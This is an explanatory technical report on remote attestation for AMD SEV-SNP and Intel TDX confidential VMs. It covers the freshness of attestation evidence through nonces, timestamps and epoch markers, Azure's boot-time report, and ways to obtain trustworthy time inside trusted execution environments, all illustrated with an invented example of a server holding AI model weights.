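# Freshness of attestation evidence and the limits of attesting a workload only at launch

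## What an attestation report says, and about which moment

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed proof of the software loaded on it and the hardware that software runs on. This proof, the attestation report, is a short data structure, about a kilobyte long in AMD's version, and the signing key normally derives from secrets that the manufacturer fused into the chip. Network operators use attestation to keep compromised machines off their networks, and owners of AI models can use it to decide which rented servers may hold the model's weights. Most of a report's contents date from the moment the software started, even when the signature is only seconds old, which matters a good deal for software that runs for weeks.

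On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read and rewrite the memory of every virtual machine it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area protected by the processor, which should prevent the operating system and hypervisor outside it from reading or altering what is inside. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs as a TEE. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. The host, meaning the machine's operator and its hypervisor, is untrusted.

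The host still has considerable power over the VM. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), it can pause, resume, snapshot and migrate the VM at will, control its devices, and switch it off. Neither vendor promises to resist physical attacks on the chip and its memory. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, therefore advises customers not to rely on the technology where the cloud provider itself may be hostile.

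### A model server that runs for 40 days

This report uses an invented example throughout. A company owns an AI model and rents a server in someone else's data centre. It packs an operating system kernel and its serving software into a VM image that loads in full at launch, and stores the encrypted model weights on disk. On day 0 the host starts the confidential VM. The VM obtains a report from the processor, sends it to be checked, and receives the key to the weights. It then decrypts the weights, starts answering customers' requests, and runs for 40 days without a restart.

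*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes this standard pattern among its use cases. In its example, a manufacturer's service releases a machine-learning model, or the key to an encrypted copy, once the device has passed attestation. The document also names the roles. The VM is the attester, which produces evidence about itself in the form of signed claims such as the hardware report. The verifier checks this evidence against a policy and reference values, here the hash that the company computed from its own image, and issues a signed attestation result. The relying party, here the company's key server, acts on that result. The VM can take the result to the key server itself (the passport model), or the key server can forward the VM's evidence to the verifier (the background-check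 model).

Each of these handovers happens at a different time. An appendix to the RFC lists them as separate events, including the creation of a value, the generation of evidence, the generation of a result, the relying party's appraisal of that result, the operation the relying party then performs, and the result's expiry. In the example, the operation is the key server's release of a key. Everything on the list, except perhaps the expiry, happens in the first minutes of day 0, before the 40 days of serving customers.

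### The contents of a report

The central item is the launch measurement, a hash of what the host loaded into the VM before it started running. On an AMD chip a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, computes it while the host hands over the initial memory page by page. For each page the Secure Processor hashes a record that includes the digest so far:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

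Each step includes the result of the one before, so the final measurement depends on every byte it covers and on the order and location in which those bytes are loaded. According to Asad and colleagues, it typically covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover file systems that the VM mounts from disk, code that the VM downloads or anything that changes while the VM runs. In the example, the measurement therefore covers the serving software but not the weights. TDX works similarly. Intel describes TDX's MRTD register as a SHA-384 measurement that accumulates while the VM is being built, and separate registers can record further measurements at run time.

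Besides this number, the report contains other values from different moments. AMD's firmware specification and the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* give enough detail to date the main ones.

| Content | Name in the report | Moment when the value arises |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MEASUREMENT (SEV-SNP), MRTD (TDX) | Construction of the VM, before its first instruction |
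| Debug setting | DEBUG bit in POLICY (SEV-SNP) | Launch |
| Data from the host | HOST_DATA (SEV-SNP) | Launch |
| Platform version at the start | LAUNCH_TCB (SEV-SNP), TEE_TCB_SVN (TDX) | Launch; on SEV-SNP also import from another machine |
| Platform version now | CURRENT_TCB (SEV-SNP), TEE_TCB_SVN_2 (TDX) | Creation of the report |
| Caller-supplied data, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA (SEV-SNP), REPORTDATA (TDX) | Request for the report |
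| Signature | SIGNATURE (SEV-SNP), part of the quote (TDX) | Creation of the report; on TDX, a second step just after it |

The debug setting has to be off in production, since debugging gives the host access to the VM's memory. The platform version identifies the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On two recent generations of AMD server chips, it is a 64-bit number that combines the versions of the SEV-SNP firmware, the processor's microcode and two pieces of Secure Processor software.

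A report carries the platform version twice because the platform can change while a VM is running. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns customers that updates to the AMD Secure Processor's firmware count as host events and can happen at any time. On Intel machines, the host can replace the TDX module, the software between the host and its VMs, while those VMs are running. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this should have almost no visible effect inside the VMs. After such an update, TEE_TCB_SVN_2 changes while TEE_TCB_SVN keeps its launch value. The newest SEV-SNP report format similarly has one field for the security mitigations active at launch and another for those currently active.

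The VM controls one part of the report, the 64 bytes of caller-supplied data, which the firmware copies in without interpreting. The VM can use this field for a nonce (an unpredictable value that the checker has just sent) or for the hash of a public key, which lets the key server verify that its encrypted connection ends inside the attested VM. On SEV-SNP, the host can also request a report on a VM directly from the firmware, but the firmware then fills this field with zeros, so a correct nonce also indicates that the request came from software inside the VM.

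The signature covers all of these fields, old and new. On SEV-SNP, it covers the first 672 bytes of the report, which include no date field. On TDX, the TDX module first produces a report that only the same machine can check. A separate enclave on that machine then verifies the report and turns it into a signed "quote" for remote parties.

### Four questions about time

Suppose two things go wrong in the example. On day 9 an attacker uses a crafted request to exploit a bug in the serving software and takes control of the VM. On day 25 the processor's vendor announces a flaw in the platform firmware and publishes a fix, which the host does not install. On day 40 the company asks the VM for a new report, and the signature is valid.

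The company may now want to know when the processor signed this report, when the values in it were produced, whether the vendor data behind the verdict was current, and what has happened since. People easily confuse these four questions because their answers are nearly the same on day 0, but by day 40 the answers differ.

A signature alone does not show when a report was signed, and ANSSI points out that someone could capture a report in a genuine environment and replay it elsewhere. A nonce guards against this, because the processor cannot have signed the value before the company generated it, but the nonce has to be included in the hardware report itself. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential VMs in public clouds, found a case on Microsoft's Azure where it is not. A layer of Azure software requests the hardware report while the VM is loading and stores it in a virtual TPM, a software version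 of the security chip that keeps measurements. Data the customer supplies later can make the token from Azure's verification service fresh, but the underlying hardware report is still the one from boot.

With a nonce alone, the checker cannot tell an old value from a new one, because the nonce dates the set of claims as a whole. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the values in a claim may be much older than the signature over them, and they make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still fresh. The report of day 40 contains, under one signature, a current platform version that is a few seconds old and a launch measurement that is 40 days old. The measurement remains a true record of day 0 for as long as the VM exists, but it does not describe the VM on day 40.

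To judge a report, the verifier also needs collateral, which consists of vendor-signed certificates, revocation lists and information about which platform versions are out of date. Asad and colleagues tell verifiers to consult AMD's revocation list and to enforce a minimum version, because old firmware may have known weaknesses. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process that begins when some part of the TCB needs an update. Attestation can reflect the update only after all relevant parties have deployed it. Suppose the company's verifier last refreshed its collateral on day 20, and the vendor's data has marked the platform's firmware as outdated since day 25. The verifier will still pass the platform on day 40, because its collateral predates the change and the signature verifies with either version.

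Neither the day 0 report nor the day 40 report reveals the attacker of day 9. The first predates her. By the time of the second, she controls the VM, so she can accept the company's nonce, request a report from the Secure Processor and send it back. The measurement matches the reference value because nothing about the launch has changed. The identifier that AMD's firmware assigns to each VM for its lifetime also matches the one from day 0, so the company can confirm that this is the same VM that received the key. All of this evidence is accurate, but the attacker still has the weights. Asad and colleagues write that attestation of the initial state "says nothing about runtime state", and that a measurement establishes which code started but does not guarantee how that code behaves.

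### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call what happened to the company a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap, the interval in which a checked state can change before someone acts on the check. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) describes this gap for the TPM, the security chip whose registers hold measurements of a computer's software. A register reflects code and data as they were when the machine measured them, but the chip may sign an attestation or use a credential based on that register much later. The researchers demonstrated the consequence by altering loaded code and static data after the measurement, as an attacker with sufficient privileges could. As a remedy, they explored combining the TPM with the processor's memory management unit, which governs access to memory.

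More frequent checks do not fully solve the problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020), which deals with small embedded devices, describes the gap as not knowing a device's state before a measurement or between two measurements. If malicious code arrives after one check and deletes itself before the next, both checks will come back clean. The paper also reports a design that closes this gap with overhead low enough for low-end devices, but these devices are much simpler to monitor than a VM with a full operating system.

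The running example contains two such gaps. A few seconds pass between the signing of the report on day 0 and the release of the key, and the VM then uses the key for 40 days. Techniques for proving freshness address the first gap. Birkholz and colleagues note that the attester's state can always change immediately after it generates the evidence, so the aim is only to keep the evidence recent enough for the checking party to accept. They leave the threshold to each party's own policy, and they consider some looseness useful because it lets a system cache and reuse evidence that takes significant resources to produce. A threshold applied at key release, however strict, gives no assurance about what the VM does on day 9.

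### Why designers measure at launch

The case for attesting at launch, despite these limits, begins with when a VM can safely receive a key. ANSSI argues that the host could read any secret inside the VM image, because it receives the image unencrypted, the form the processor needs to start executing it. The secret therefore has to arrive after the VM has booted. But a tampered VM would leak whatever it received, so the secret's owner has to check the VM before sending anything. The check therefore falls between the start of the VM and the start of its confidential work, when the owner needs a statement of what the host loaded.

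Launch is also the last moment at which anyone can predict what the memory should contain. The company built the image, so it can compute the expected hash on its own machines, provided that its build process yields the same bytes every time. AMD's firmware gives each VM random communication keys, but it keeps the hash predictable by excluding the contents of the page that holds them from the measurement. An hour later the memory holds customers' requests, intermediate results and session keys, for which nobody has a reference value.

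Measuring at launch is also practical. The Secure Processor already handles every page of the initial image then, and afterwards it does not interfere with the running VM, which is partly why confidential VMs are fast enough to be worth using. Measuring at launch also lets the Secure Processor reject a bad image. If the owner supplies a signed statement of the expected measurement, the firmware compares it with the actual measurement at the end of the launch and does not let the VM run if they differ.

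Attesting only at launch suits a small program that loads once and never changes. It suits a full virtual machine less well. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes measurements that stop at the early boot stages, since kernels, drivers and applications load afterwards. ANSSI adds that the host can give a VM more memory pages after startup and that the report does not reflect their contents. The usual solution is a chain that starts with the measured code, in which each piece of code checks the next before running it. In October 2025, ANSSI concluded that no public cloud yet allowed customers to attest every link of such a chain for a confidential VM.

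## Nonces, timestamps and epoch markers

An AMD attestation report has no date field, so a verifier needs another way to tell how old the signature is. RFC 9334 describes three methods. The attester can sign the time from a clock, a nonce that the verifier has just sent, or an epoch marker that a third party broadcasts at intervals. The RFC calls claims fresh if they still reflect the attester's latest state. All three methods date only the signature, so the verifier has to infer whether the claims are still fresh.

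The methods differ mainly in what they require of the parties. In this table, the checker is the party that judges the message, either the verifier (for evidence) or the relying party (for an attestation result).

| | Signed timestamp | Nonce | Epoch marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a clock | Attester and checker, roughly synchronised | Checker, to time the reply | Distributor of the markers |
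| What the checker has to remember | Nothing | Every nonce still awaiting a reply | The last few markers, however many attesters there are |
| Extra round trips | None | One | None, if the markers arrive by broadcast |
| Replay it stops | Evidence older than the threshold | Evidence signed before the nonce existed | Evidence from epochs the checker no longer accepts |

### Signed timestamps

The attester reads its clock, adds the time to its claims, signs everything and sends it off. The verifier then applies one test:

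time of appraisal − time of evidence < threshold

The attester's timestamp and the verifier's current time come from different clocks, so the age threshold has to allow for the largest permitted difference between them. Suppose the threshold is five minutes and the clocks may differ by up to one minute. If the attester's clock is a minute ahead, evidence that is almost six minutes old still passes. If it is a minute behind, new evidence already looks a minute old when it is signed and has only four minutes to reach the verifier.

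With timestamps, the attester can send its evidence in one message, and the verifier doesn't need to keep records. However, anyone who captures the evidence can resend it until it passes the verifier's age threshold, unless the verifier keeps a list of the evidence it has already accepted.

The attester can also attach a separate time to each claim, and the verifier can then apply the same test to the claim:

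time of appraisal − time of the claim's value < threshold

In the running example, a launch measurement stamped day 0 would fail this test on day 40 with any threshold under 40 days, even if the signature were only seconds old.

Timestamps require the attester to have a clock it can trust, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the protected area, which they cannot trust. If a confidential VM relies on the host's clock, the host can set that clock a week ahead, collect evidence bearing next week's date, and present it when that date arrives. On SEV-SNP, the VM's own software would also have to put the timestamp into the caller-supplied data, since the AMD Secure Processor adds none. The next section covers ways around the lack of a trusted clock.

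### Nonces

With a nonce, only the verifier needs a clock. It generates an unpredictable value, notes the time and sends the value to the VM. The VM passes it to the processor as caller-supplied data, the processor signs the report, and the VM returns it. The verifier checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent, and then applies this test:

time of appraisal − time of sending the nonce < threshold

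The verifier uses its own clock to record when it sends a nonce and when it receives the signed report. The processor must have signed between those two times, so the difference is an upper limit on the age of the signature when the report arrives. If the verifier deletes each nonce after its first use, the same report cannot pass twice.

The VM's operating system does not enforce freshness. On Linux, a program requests a report by supplying up to 64 bytes of its choice. The Linux kernel's interface documentation (2023) recommends including a nonce to protect against replay, but the kernel accepts any content. The nonce gives no protection if the verifier does not check it.

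For the age of the values under the signature, the RFC gives a second test, in which the attester states how much time passed between the creation of a value and the signing of the evidence:

(time of appraisal − time of sending the nonce) + (time of evidence − time of the claim's value) < threshold

The first bracket comes from the verifier's clock and the second from the attester's. The attester's clock can show the wrong date without affecting the test, because the test uses only the interval between two of that clock's readings.

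Suppose that on day 40 the company sends a nonce, receives the report two seconds later and allows a maximum age of five minutes, or 300 seconds. In the first test, the age is 2 seconds, so the report passes. The second test adds the age of the launch measurement, which is 40 days, or 3,456,000 seconds. The total is 3,456,002 seconds, so the measurement fails even though the signature on it is recent. For the current platform version in the same report, the added age is close to zero, so the total is about two seconds.

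A failure of this kind is not evidence of tampering. A launch measurement can only get older, so a company that applied the second test to it with a one-day threshold would have to restart the VM daily. The test is more useful for values that the attester can measure again.

It also depends on the attester's honesty. Birkholz and colleagues allow it only where the verifier trusts the attester to state the interval correctly. AMD's report has no field for such an interval, so software in the VM would have to supply it, and from day 9 the attacker controls that software. The company doesn't need the VM to supply the age of the launch measurement. It recorded the VM's identifier on day 0, so it knows from its own clock that the launch happened at least 40 days ago.

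In the passport model, the VM may hold an attestation result for some time before presenting it, so the relying party needs its own nonce. The VM returns this second nonce with the result and reports how long ago it generated the underlying evidence. The relying party adds that interval to the delay it measured, so it must again trust the VM's arithmetic. The background-check model needs only one nonce, which the verifier generates and the relying party forwards to the VM. The relying party can therefore time the whole exchange on its own clock.

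A verifier can also combine nonces with timestamps. If the attester has a tamper-proof but unsynchronised clock, a single nonce exchange can establish the offset between that clock and the verifier's. After that, the attester can send any number of timestamped messages without waiting for a new nonce.

Some protocols don't provide for the extra round trip that a nonce requires. A device applying for a certificate, for example, sends the certificate authority a single request, perhaps with evidence that secure hardware holds its private key, before the authority can send a nonce. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, propose adding a preliminary exchange to three existing certificate protocols. The device requests a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes, and the authority can specify how many seconds it remains valid. Evidence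 made with that nonce counts as fresh until the nonce expires, so a longer validity period lets the device delay sending evidence for longer. If the device contains several attesters, the lead attester can distribute the nonce to the others.

Like the RFC, Tschofenig and colleagues caution that a new nonce does not renew the other claims. The measurement of a second-stage bootloader, for example, normally changes only when someone updates the bootloader.

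### Epoch markers

A verifier that checks thousands of VMs has to generate, send and remember a nonce for each check. The third method in the RFC replaces these nonces with one shared value. A distributor sends out a new identifier at intervals, each attester puts the latest one into its evidence, and the verifier checks whether that identifier is still current. Identifiers do not have to contain a time or increase from one to the next.

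The RFC describes only the principle. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies data formats for it. The distributor, called the Epoch Bell, makes a marker valid by signing it. Attesters and verifiers can request a marker when they need one, subscribe to markers, or listen to a broadcast. The draft defines several types of marker for different kinds of Bell.

| Marker type | Content | What the receiver needs |
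|---|---|---|
| Time tag | A time from a trusted clock | A policy on how old a marker may be |
| Time-stamp information, in two encodings | Data from an existing time-stamping authority, under the Bell's signature | The same |
| Epoch tick | One arbitrary value for all participants | The set of ticks it still accepts |
| Epoch tick list | Several ticks, which participants use in order | A record of the next unused tick |
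| Counter | A number that rises with every marker | The highest number accepted so far |
| Epoclet | A time in whole seconds with an authentication code | The secret key for the code and a synchronised clock |

The epoclet was added after the March 2026 version. It suits a cloud verifier that runs on many servers. With ordinary nonces, the VM's reply must reach the server that generated the nonce, or the servers must share their records. With epoclets, the servers share a secret key instead. One server creates a token containing the time and an authentication code computed over it with the key, and any other server can later recompute the code and read the time. The token takes up at most 64 bytes, so it fits into the caller-supplied field of an AMD or Intel report. But servers that store nothing cannot detect when the same report arrives twice within the permitted time.

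The draft is not yet a standard. The newest version dates from 3 July 2026 and expires on 4 January 2027. The IETF's working group on attestation intends it for the Standards Track and had planned its final review within the group for February 2026. In March, the draft's status page still listed follow-up work by its shepherd, who guides it through the process. The July version still includes a request for the internet's number registry to allocate the codes that would identify each marker type.

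Epoch markers do not reach everyone at the same time, so a verifier that accepted only the latest one would reject evidence from honest participants. Under the RFC, the verifier therefore keeps a window of recent markers. The window holds more markers when the difference in delivery time between the fastest and slowest participants is larger, and fewer when the interval between markers is longer.

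Suppose the Bell issues a marker every 60 seconds, and a VM on a slow link receives each one 90 seconds after the verifier does. The verifier receives marker 1 at second 0, marker 2 at second 60 and marker 3 at second 120. The VM doesn't receive marker 2 until second 150, so at second 149 it is still signing marker 1, the latest it has, although the verifier already has marker 3. The window therefore has to hold three markers, and marker 1 drops out when marker 4 arrives at second 180.

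This tolerance also helps a dishonest attester. A VM on a fast link can sign evidence with marker 1 at second 0 and hold it back for nearly three minutes. The draft warns that an attester can store up "good" evidence while in a good state and release it after its state has changed. But if the window is too short, the verifier rejects evidence from distant attesters as stale. For very slow links, Birkholz and colleagues suggest giving attesters a list of ticks in advance. The attester could then sign evidence for later ticks before their turn comes, so the order of the ticks alone does not show when the evidence was signed.

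Replaying stored evidence helps an attacker only if new evidence would look different. The attacker who takes over the workload on day 9 doesn't need to replay anything, because her takeover leaves the launch measurement unchanged. If the system measured itself again while running, she could replay a report from before the attack to hide the change.

The draft also allows the attester to sign both a marker and a nonce from the verifier. The nonce ties the evidence to one session, and others can still reuse the marker. But then the verifier has to send and remember nonces again.

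### Frozen, dropped and delayed markers

Anyone who can interfere with the epoch markers can disrupt the participants' sense of time. The RFC's security section describes several ways to do this, and securing the network connection in the ordinary way prevents only some of them.

An attacker who can alter epoch markers can feed all participants the same marker indefinitely, so that old evidence never goes out of date. Integrity protection and sender authentication prevent her from forging a valid marker, but they do not help if she has stolen the signing key of the Epoch Bell, which issues the markers, or if the Bell itself is malicious or misconfigured. A verifier that generates its own nonces avoids this dependence on a third party.

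An attacker who drops epoch markers keeps the victim in a past epoch. If the victim is an attester, its evidence soon looks stale and the verifier rejects it, so the usual result is a denial of service. In the running example, the host could do this to the VM by blocking its network traffic, but it would gain little because it can already switch the VM off. If the connection numbers its messages, the receiver can detect missing or out-of-order markers.

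Delayed markers are harder to deal with than dropped or reordered ones. An attacker who controls a router in front of the verifier can hold back the markers for an hour. The verifier then keeps treating the old epoch as current, so at the end of the hour it still accepts evidence from the start, even if someone has compromised the attester in between. When the markers arrive, their signatures are valid, none is missing and the order is correct. Birkholz and colleagues state that detecting drops and reordering does not prevent this attack.

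The verifier needs its own measure of time to notice the delay. It can compare the time in a marker with a synchronised clock, but epoch markers were supposed to make that clock unnecessary. It can also fetch a marker from the Bell with a fresh nonce, which the draft provides for, and time the reply. This limits the possible delay to the length of the exchange but adds another round trip.

### The boot-time report on Azure

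A nonce can show that the hardware report is fresh only if it reaches the hardware. On Amazon's cloud, according to *SoK*, the guest operating system can add its own data when it requests an AMD report. On Microsoft's Azure, a paravisor requests the report at boot. This software layer runs inside the confidential VM, between the guest operating system and the AMD hardware, and contains the virtual TPM. *SoK*, from March 2025, concluded that customers could not establish the report's freshness, and Sereno, Castro and colleagues agreed in *Poster*.

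Azure's design compensates for this with a second signature. Microsoft's description of it gives the following sequence:

1. At boot, the paravisor compiles a list of "runtime claims", which includes the public half of the virtual TPM's attestation key and some of the VM's settings.
2. It hashes the list and passes the hash to the AMD Secure Processor as caller-supplied data. The processor signs a report containing the hash, and the paravisor stores the report and the list in the virtual TPM.
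3. Later, when a verifier sends a nonce, the virtual TPM uses its attestation key to sign a "quote", which contains the nonce and the measurements in the TPM's registers.
4. The verifier checks AMD's signature on the report, hashes the list of claims and compares the result with the hash in the report. Sample code in docs.rs' *az_snp_vtpm* does this for the first 32 bytes of the field. The verifier then takes the public key from the list and uses it to check the quote.

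If all the checks succeed, the nonce shows that someone holding the attestation key signed the register values within the last few seconds. AMD's signature shows that a paravisor with a particular measurement presented this key to a genuine processor at boot. Together they are good evidence that the same virtual TPM is still responding, provided the key has never left it. Anyone who extracted the key could sign new nonces on a different machine, and the old hardware report would still match.

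Customers cannot easily check that condition. *SoK* describes the paravisor as closed source, so customers cannot reproduce its measurement from code they have inspected. The researchers also could not determine how Azure generates the attestation key, which they describe as persistent. If a VM keeps the same key across restarts, a hardware report from an earlier boot would match today's quote as well as a current report does.

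The fresh quote does not update the hardware report either. Every field in that report dates from boot, including the one for the "current" platform version. If the host had changed the firmware on day 25, on day 40 the company would still see the version from day 0, even though the quote was only two seconds old.

By 2026, however, the *SoK* finding no longer fully holds. Microsoft's design reserves a 64-byte area in the virtual TPM that the guest can write to, and the paravisor copies its contents into the runtime claims. A Microsoft library for these VMs has a function that writes the caller's data there, waits three seconds to avoid picking up the old hardware report, and then reads back a new one. It is unclear whether Microsoft added this feature after the study or the researchers overlooked it.

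The developer hyperfinitism (2025) described the same procedure in a proposed change to snpguest, an open-source tool for requesting and checking AMD reports. Until then, the tool had retrieved only the boot-time report on Azure. When the guest writes its 64 bytes, the paravisor detects the write, builds a new list of claims that includes them, and has the AMD Secure Processor sign a report containing the hash of that list. The proposal describes a test with a random nonce on an Azure VM with a third-generation AMD EPYC processor.

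The guest still cannot choose the 64 bytes in AMD's report, since the paravisor fills that field with a hash of its list of claims. Of four clouds compared at the developers' conference FOSDEM (2026), Azure is the only one where guests obtain their evidence through the TPM device. But a customer can now use the hash to tie a nonce to a new hardware report. The verifier has to find the nonce in the list of claims, hash the list and compare the result with the hash in the report. A program that looks for the nonce directly in AMD's field will reject a valid report, and hyperfinitism's change left the handling of the claims list for later. A verifier that follows these steps will also detect if three seconds were too short, because the old list does not contain its nonce.

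With this route, the company can learn on day 40 which platform version the VM is then running on. It has to trust Microsoft's paravisor to pass on the nonce, and the launch measurement in the new report is still the one taken at launch.

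## Obtaining trustworthy time inside a trusted execution environment

The tests for nonces and timestamps assume that the checking party has a reliable clock, which is hard to get inside a TEE. A virtual machine normally reads the date from a virtual clock set by the host, then corrects it by querying a time server over a connection that passes through the host. The host also decides when the VM's virtual processors run. An untrusted host can therefore supply a false date, pause the VM for an hour, or hold back the time server's response.

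### Date, duration and order

To check whether a certificate has expired, a program needs absolute time, meaning the date and time of day in the outside world. To check whether a reply took longer than five minutes, it needs only elapsed time, which any counter that ticks at a known, steady rate can measure. To establish that one event followed another, it needs no clock, because a nonce or a counter that only goes up is enough. Some systems use such counters to protect against rollback.

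If the host can pause a program, elapsed time becomes ambiguous. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a toolkit for small devices that offers two time readings to an enclave, a protected area holding a single program or part of one. One reading counts ticks since the device last restarted, and the other counts only the ticks while the enclave was running. If the device runs other software for an hour, only the count since restart advances, so a program needs that count to judge whether something is too old.

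### The processor's time-stamp counter

Intel and AMD processors contain a time-stamp counter (TSC), which a program can read with one instruction. On recent Intel processors, it advances at a fixed rate. But on an ordinary machine, the operating system can overwrite the counter, and the hypervisor can apply a multiplier and an offset to the value each VM reads. Hypervisors use these controls to keep a VM's time steady when it moves between cores. A hostile host could use them to hide an hour's pause or run the VM's clock at half speed.

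AMD's Secure TSC takes these controls away from the host once the VM has started. The hardware computes the VM's reading itself:

VM's reading = physical counter × scale + offset

Juffinger, Neela and Gruss, in *Not So Secure TSC*, tested this by lowering the host's counter in steps from 10.1 trillion to 2.0 trillion ticks over 2.5 seconds. The VM's reading was unaffected. Readings on different cores never differed by more than about 0.13 seconds at 2 GHz, which is precise enough for checking expiry dates. The paper's title refers to a side effect that lets a VM calculate how long its processor has been switched on. Two VMs can compare these times to find out whether they share a machine.

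The host still decides whether to offer Secure TSC and chooses the counter's frequency before launch. Dadhania's *Add Secure TSC support for SNP guests* describes the feature as opt-in and available since Milan, the first AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. Linux added support much later, for the VM in 6.14 (Torvalds's merge) and for the host in 6.18 (Bonzini's merge). The company in the running example can check whether its VM has the feature, because the launch measurement covers the processor's starting state, which includes this setting.

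The protected counter is mandatory on TDX, as Yamahata notes in *KVM*, a change to Linux's built-in hypervisor. Intel (2025) specifies that the counter starts at zero when the host begins creating the VM. The host picks a frequency between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, which the VM can look up, so the VM can work out its own age without asking the host. At 1 GHz, for example, the counter would stand at about 3.456 quadrillion ticks after 40 days. The TDX module also checks whether the host has tampered with the processor's counter adjustment. If it has, Nakajima (2023) explains in *x86/tdx*, the attempt to enter the VM fails with an error, so the host can stop the VM from running but cannot change its count without being detected.

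Neither vendor's counter holds the date. Newer TDX modules can supply the date as seconds since the start of 1970, but they calculate it from a value that the host provides. Intel instructs VMs to treat this date as untrusted.

The VM's operating system also has to use the protected counter. In August 2026, Christopherson and Woodhouse posted the sixth version of *x86: Try to wrangle PV clocks vs. TSC*, a series of 51 Linux patches. It mainly aims to fix cases in which SEV-SNP and TDX guests take their time from a clock supplied by the untrusted hypervisor even though the secure counter is available. The guest also needs the counter's correct frequency, because an error of only 0.1% would grow to almost an hour over 40 days. Another patch, *x86/sev: Use TSC_FACTOR for Secure TSC frequency calculation*, corrected how SEV-SNP guests calculate that frequency.

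### Clocks in a separate chip

Intel's SGX, which predates TDX, protects enclaves instead of whole VMs. In the first generation, an enclave could not read the TSC directly and had to get its value from the operating system, which could alter that value. The second generation lets enclaves read the counter directly, but the host can still change it whenever the enclave is not running.

Intel once offered SGX enclaves a separate trusted clock. *SvTPM* (2019) describes it as a protected clock in the platform's management engine, a small computer alongside the main processor. An enclave received the number of seconds since a reference point, together with a nonce, and could compare two readings as long as the nonce had not changed. It could therefore measure elapsed time even when offline, but only in steps of one second. *SvTPM*, which presents a virtual TPM inside an enclave, found this too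 coarse for the TPM specification, which calls for milliseconds.

The host could still delay the clock's answer on its way to the enclave. TimeSeal, a 2019 design, defended against such delays but depended on Intel's trusted-time call, which has been deprecated since 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025).

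A physical TPM is another possible source of time, since it contains a clock and can sign the time. T3E, a 2023 design, gets its timestamps from a TPM. Each timestamp takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to obtain, so the enclave uses it several times, up to a fixed limit, and then waits for the next. If the host holds back new timestamps, the enclave soon stalls, and its users may notice the slowdown. Bettinger and colleagues point out that the right limit is hard to choose because it depends on the program, the hardware and the current load. It must be high enough to avoid blocking honest work but low enough to restrict how much delay the host can introduce.

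The machine's owner can also misconfigure the TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5% fast or slow. At 32.5% slow, it would fall 13 days behind over the 40 days of the running example. *SoK: State of the time* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, adds that neither TimeSeal nor T3E includes a secure way to synchronise with the outside world. An enclave that needs the date still has to get it over the network.

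### Asking a time server

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication, so the host cannot forge the server's answer, although it can still delay or drop it. The client notes when it sends its request (T1) and when the reply arrives (T4). The server reports when it received the request (T2) and when it replied (T3). The client then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's:

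offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

This formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to travel. If they do not, the estimate can be wrong by up to half the round-trip time, excluding the server's processing time.

Suppose a VM's clock is correct, each direction takes 15 milliseconds, and the server replies immediately. The formula gives an offset of zero. Now suppose the host holds back the reply for ten minutes. The VM is set to reject any reply that takes longer than one second, so whether it rejects this one depends on how well it can measure the wait.

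| | The host cannot alter the VM's counter | The host freezes the VM's counter during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip as the VM measures it | 10 minutes and 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Offset from the formula | −5 minutes | 0 |
| The VM's decision | Reject the answer and ask again | Accept the answer |
| Resulting error | None | 10 minutes slow |

With a protected counter and this limit, the host can introduce at most half a second of clock error per exchange. Without the counter, the limit gives no protection, because the host also controls how the round trip is measured. A nonce in the request does not help. It rules out replies created before the request, but a delayed reply is still a genuine answer, whether the host holds it for ten minutes or a week.

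If the host blocks every later answer, the VM can keep time from the last good one using its own counter. NTP allows for a drift of 15 parts per million, or 1.3 seconds a day, which would add up to about 52 seconds over 40 days.

The VM first has to find a time server it can trust. NTS relies on certificates with expiry dates, and a client that does not know the date cannot tell whether a certificate is still valid. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies a protocol that works even for clients that do not know the time, as long as they know the servers' public keys in advance. The client sends a nonce, and the server signs it together with the current time and a radius, which is the margin by which that time may be off. The Internet Engineering Steering Group has approved the protocol for publication as an experimental RFC.

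Roughtime helps expose dishonest servers. A client can derive each new nonce from the previous server's reply, which proves the order of the replies. If a later reply gives an earlier time than a previous one, by more than their uncertainty radii allow, the client has signed proof that at least one server was wrong. This check doesn't detect a host that delays packets, because a delayed request receives a later time. The client still needs a trustworthy counter to detect the delay.

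### Enclaves that check each other's clocks

SGX enclaves have no protected counter, so researchers have tried to make several of them keep time together. In Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer's *Triad* (2023), each enclave monitors the timestamp counter (TSC) in a dedicated thread. The host cannot change the counter while that thread runs uninterrupted, and the processor notifies the enclave after each interruption. The enclave then marks its time as tainted and requests the time from the other enclaves. It contacts a remote time server only if none of them can provide it.

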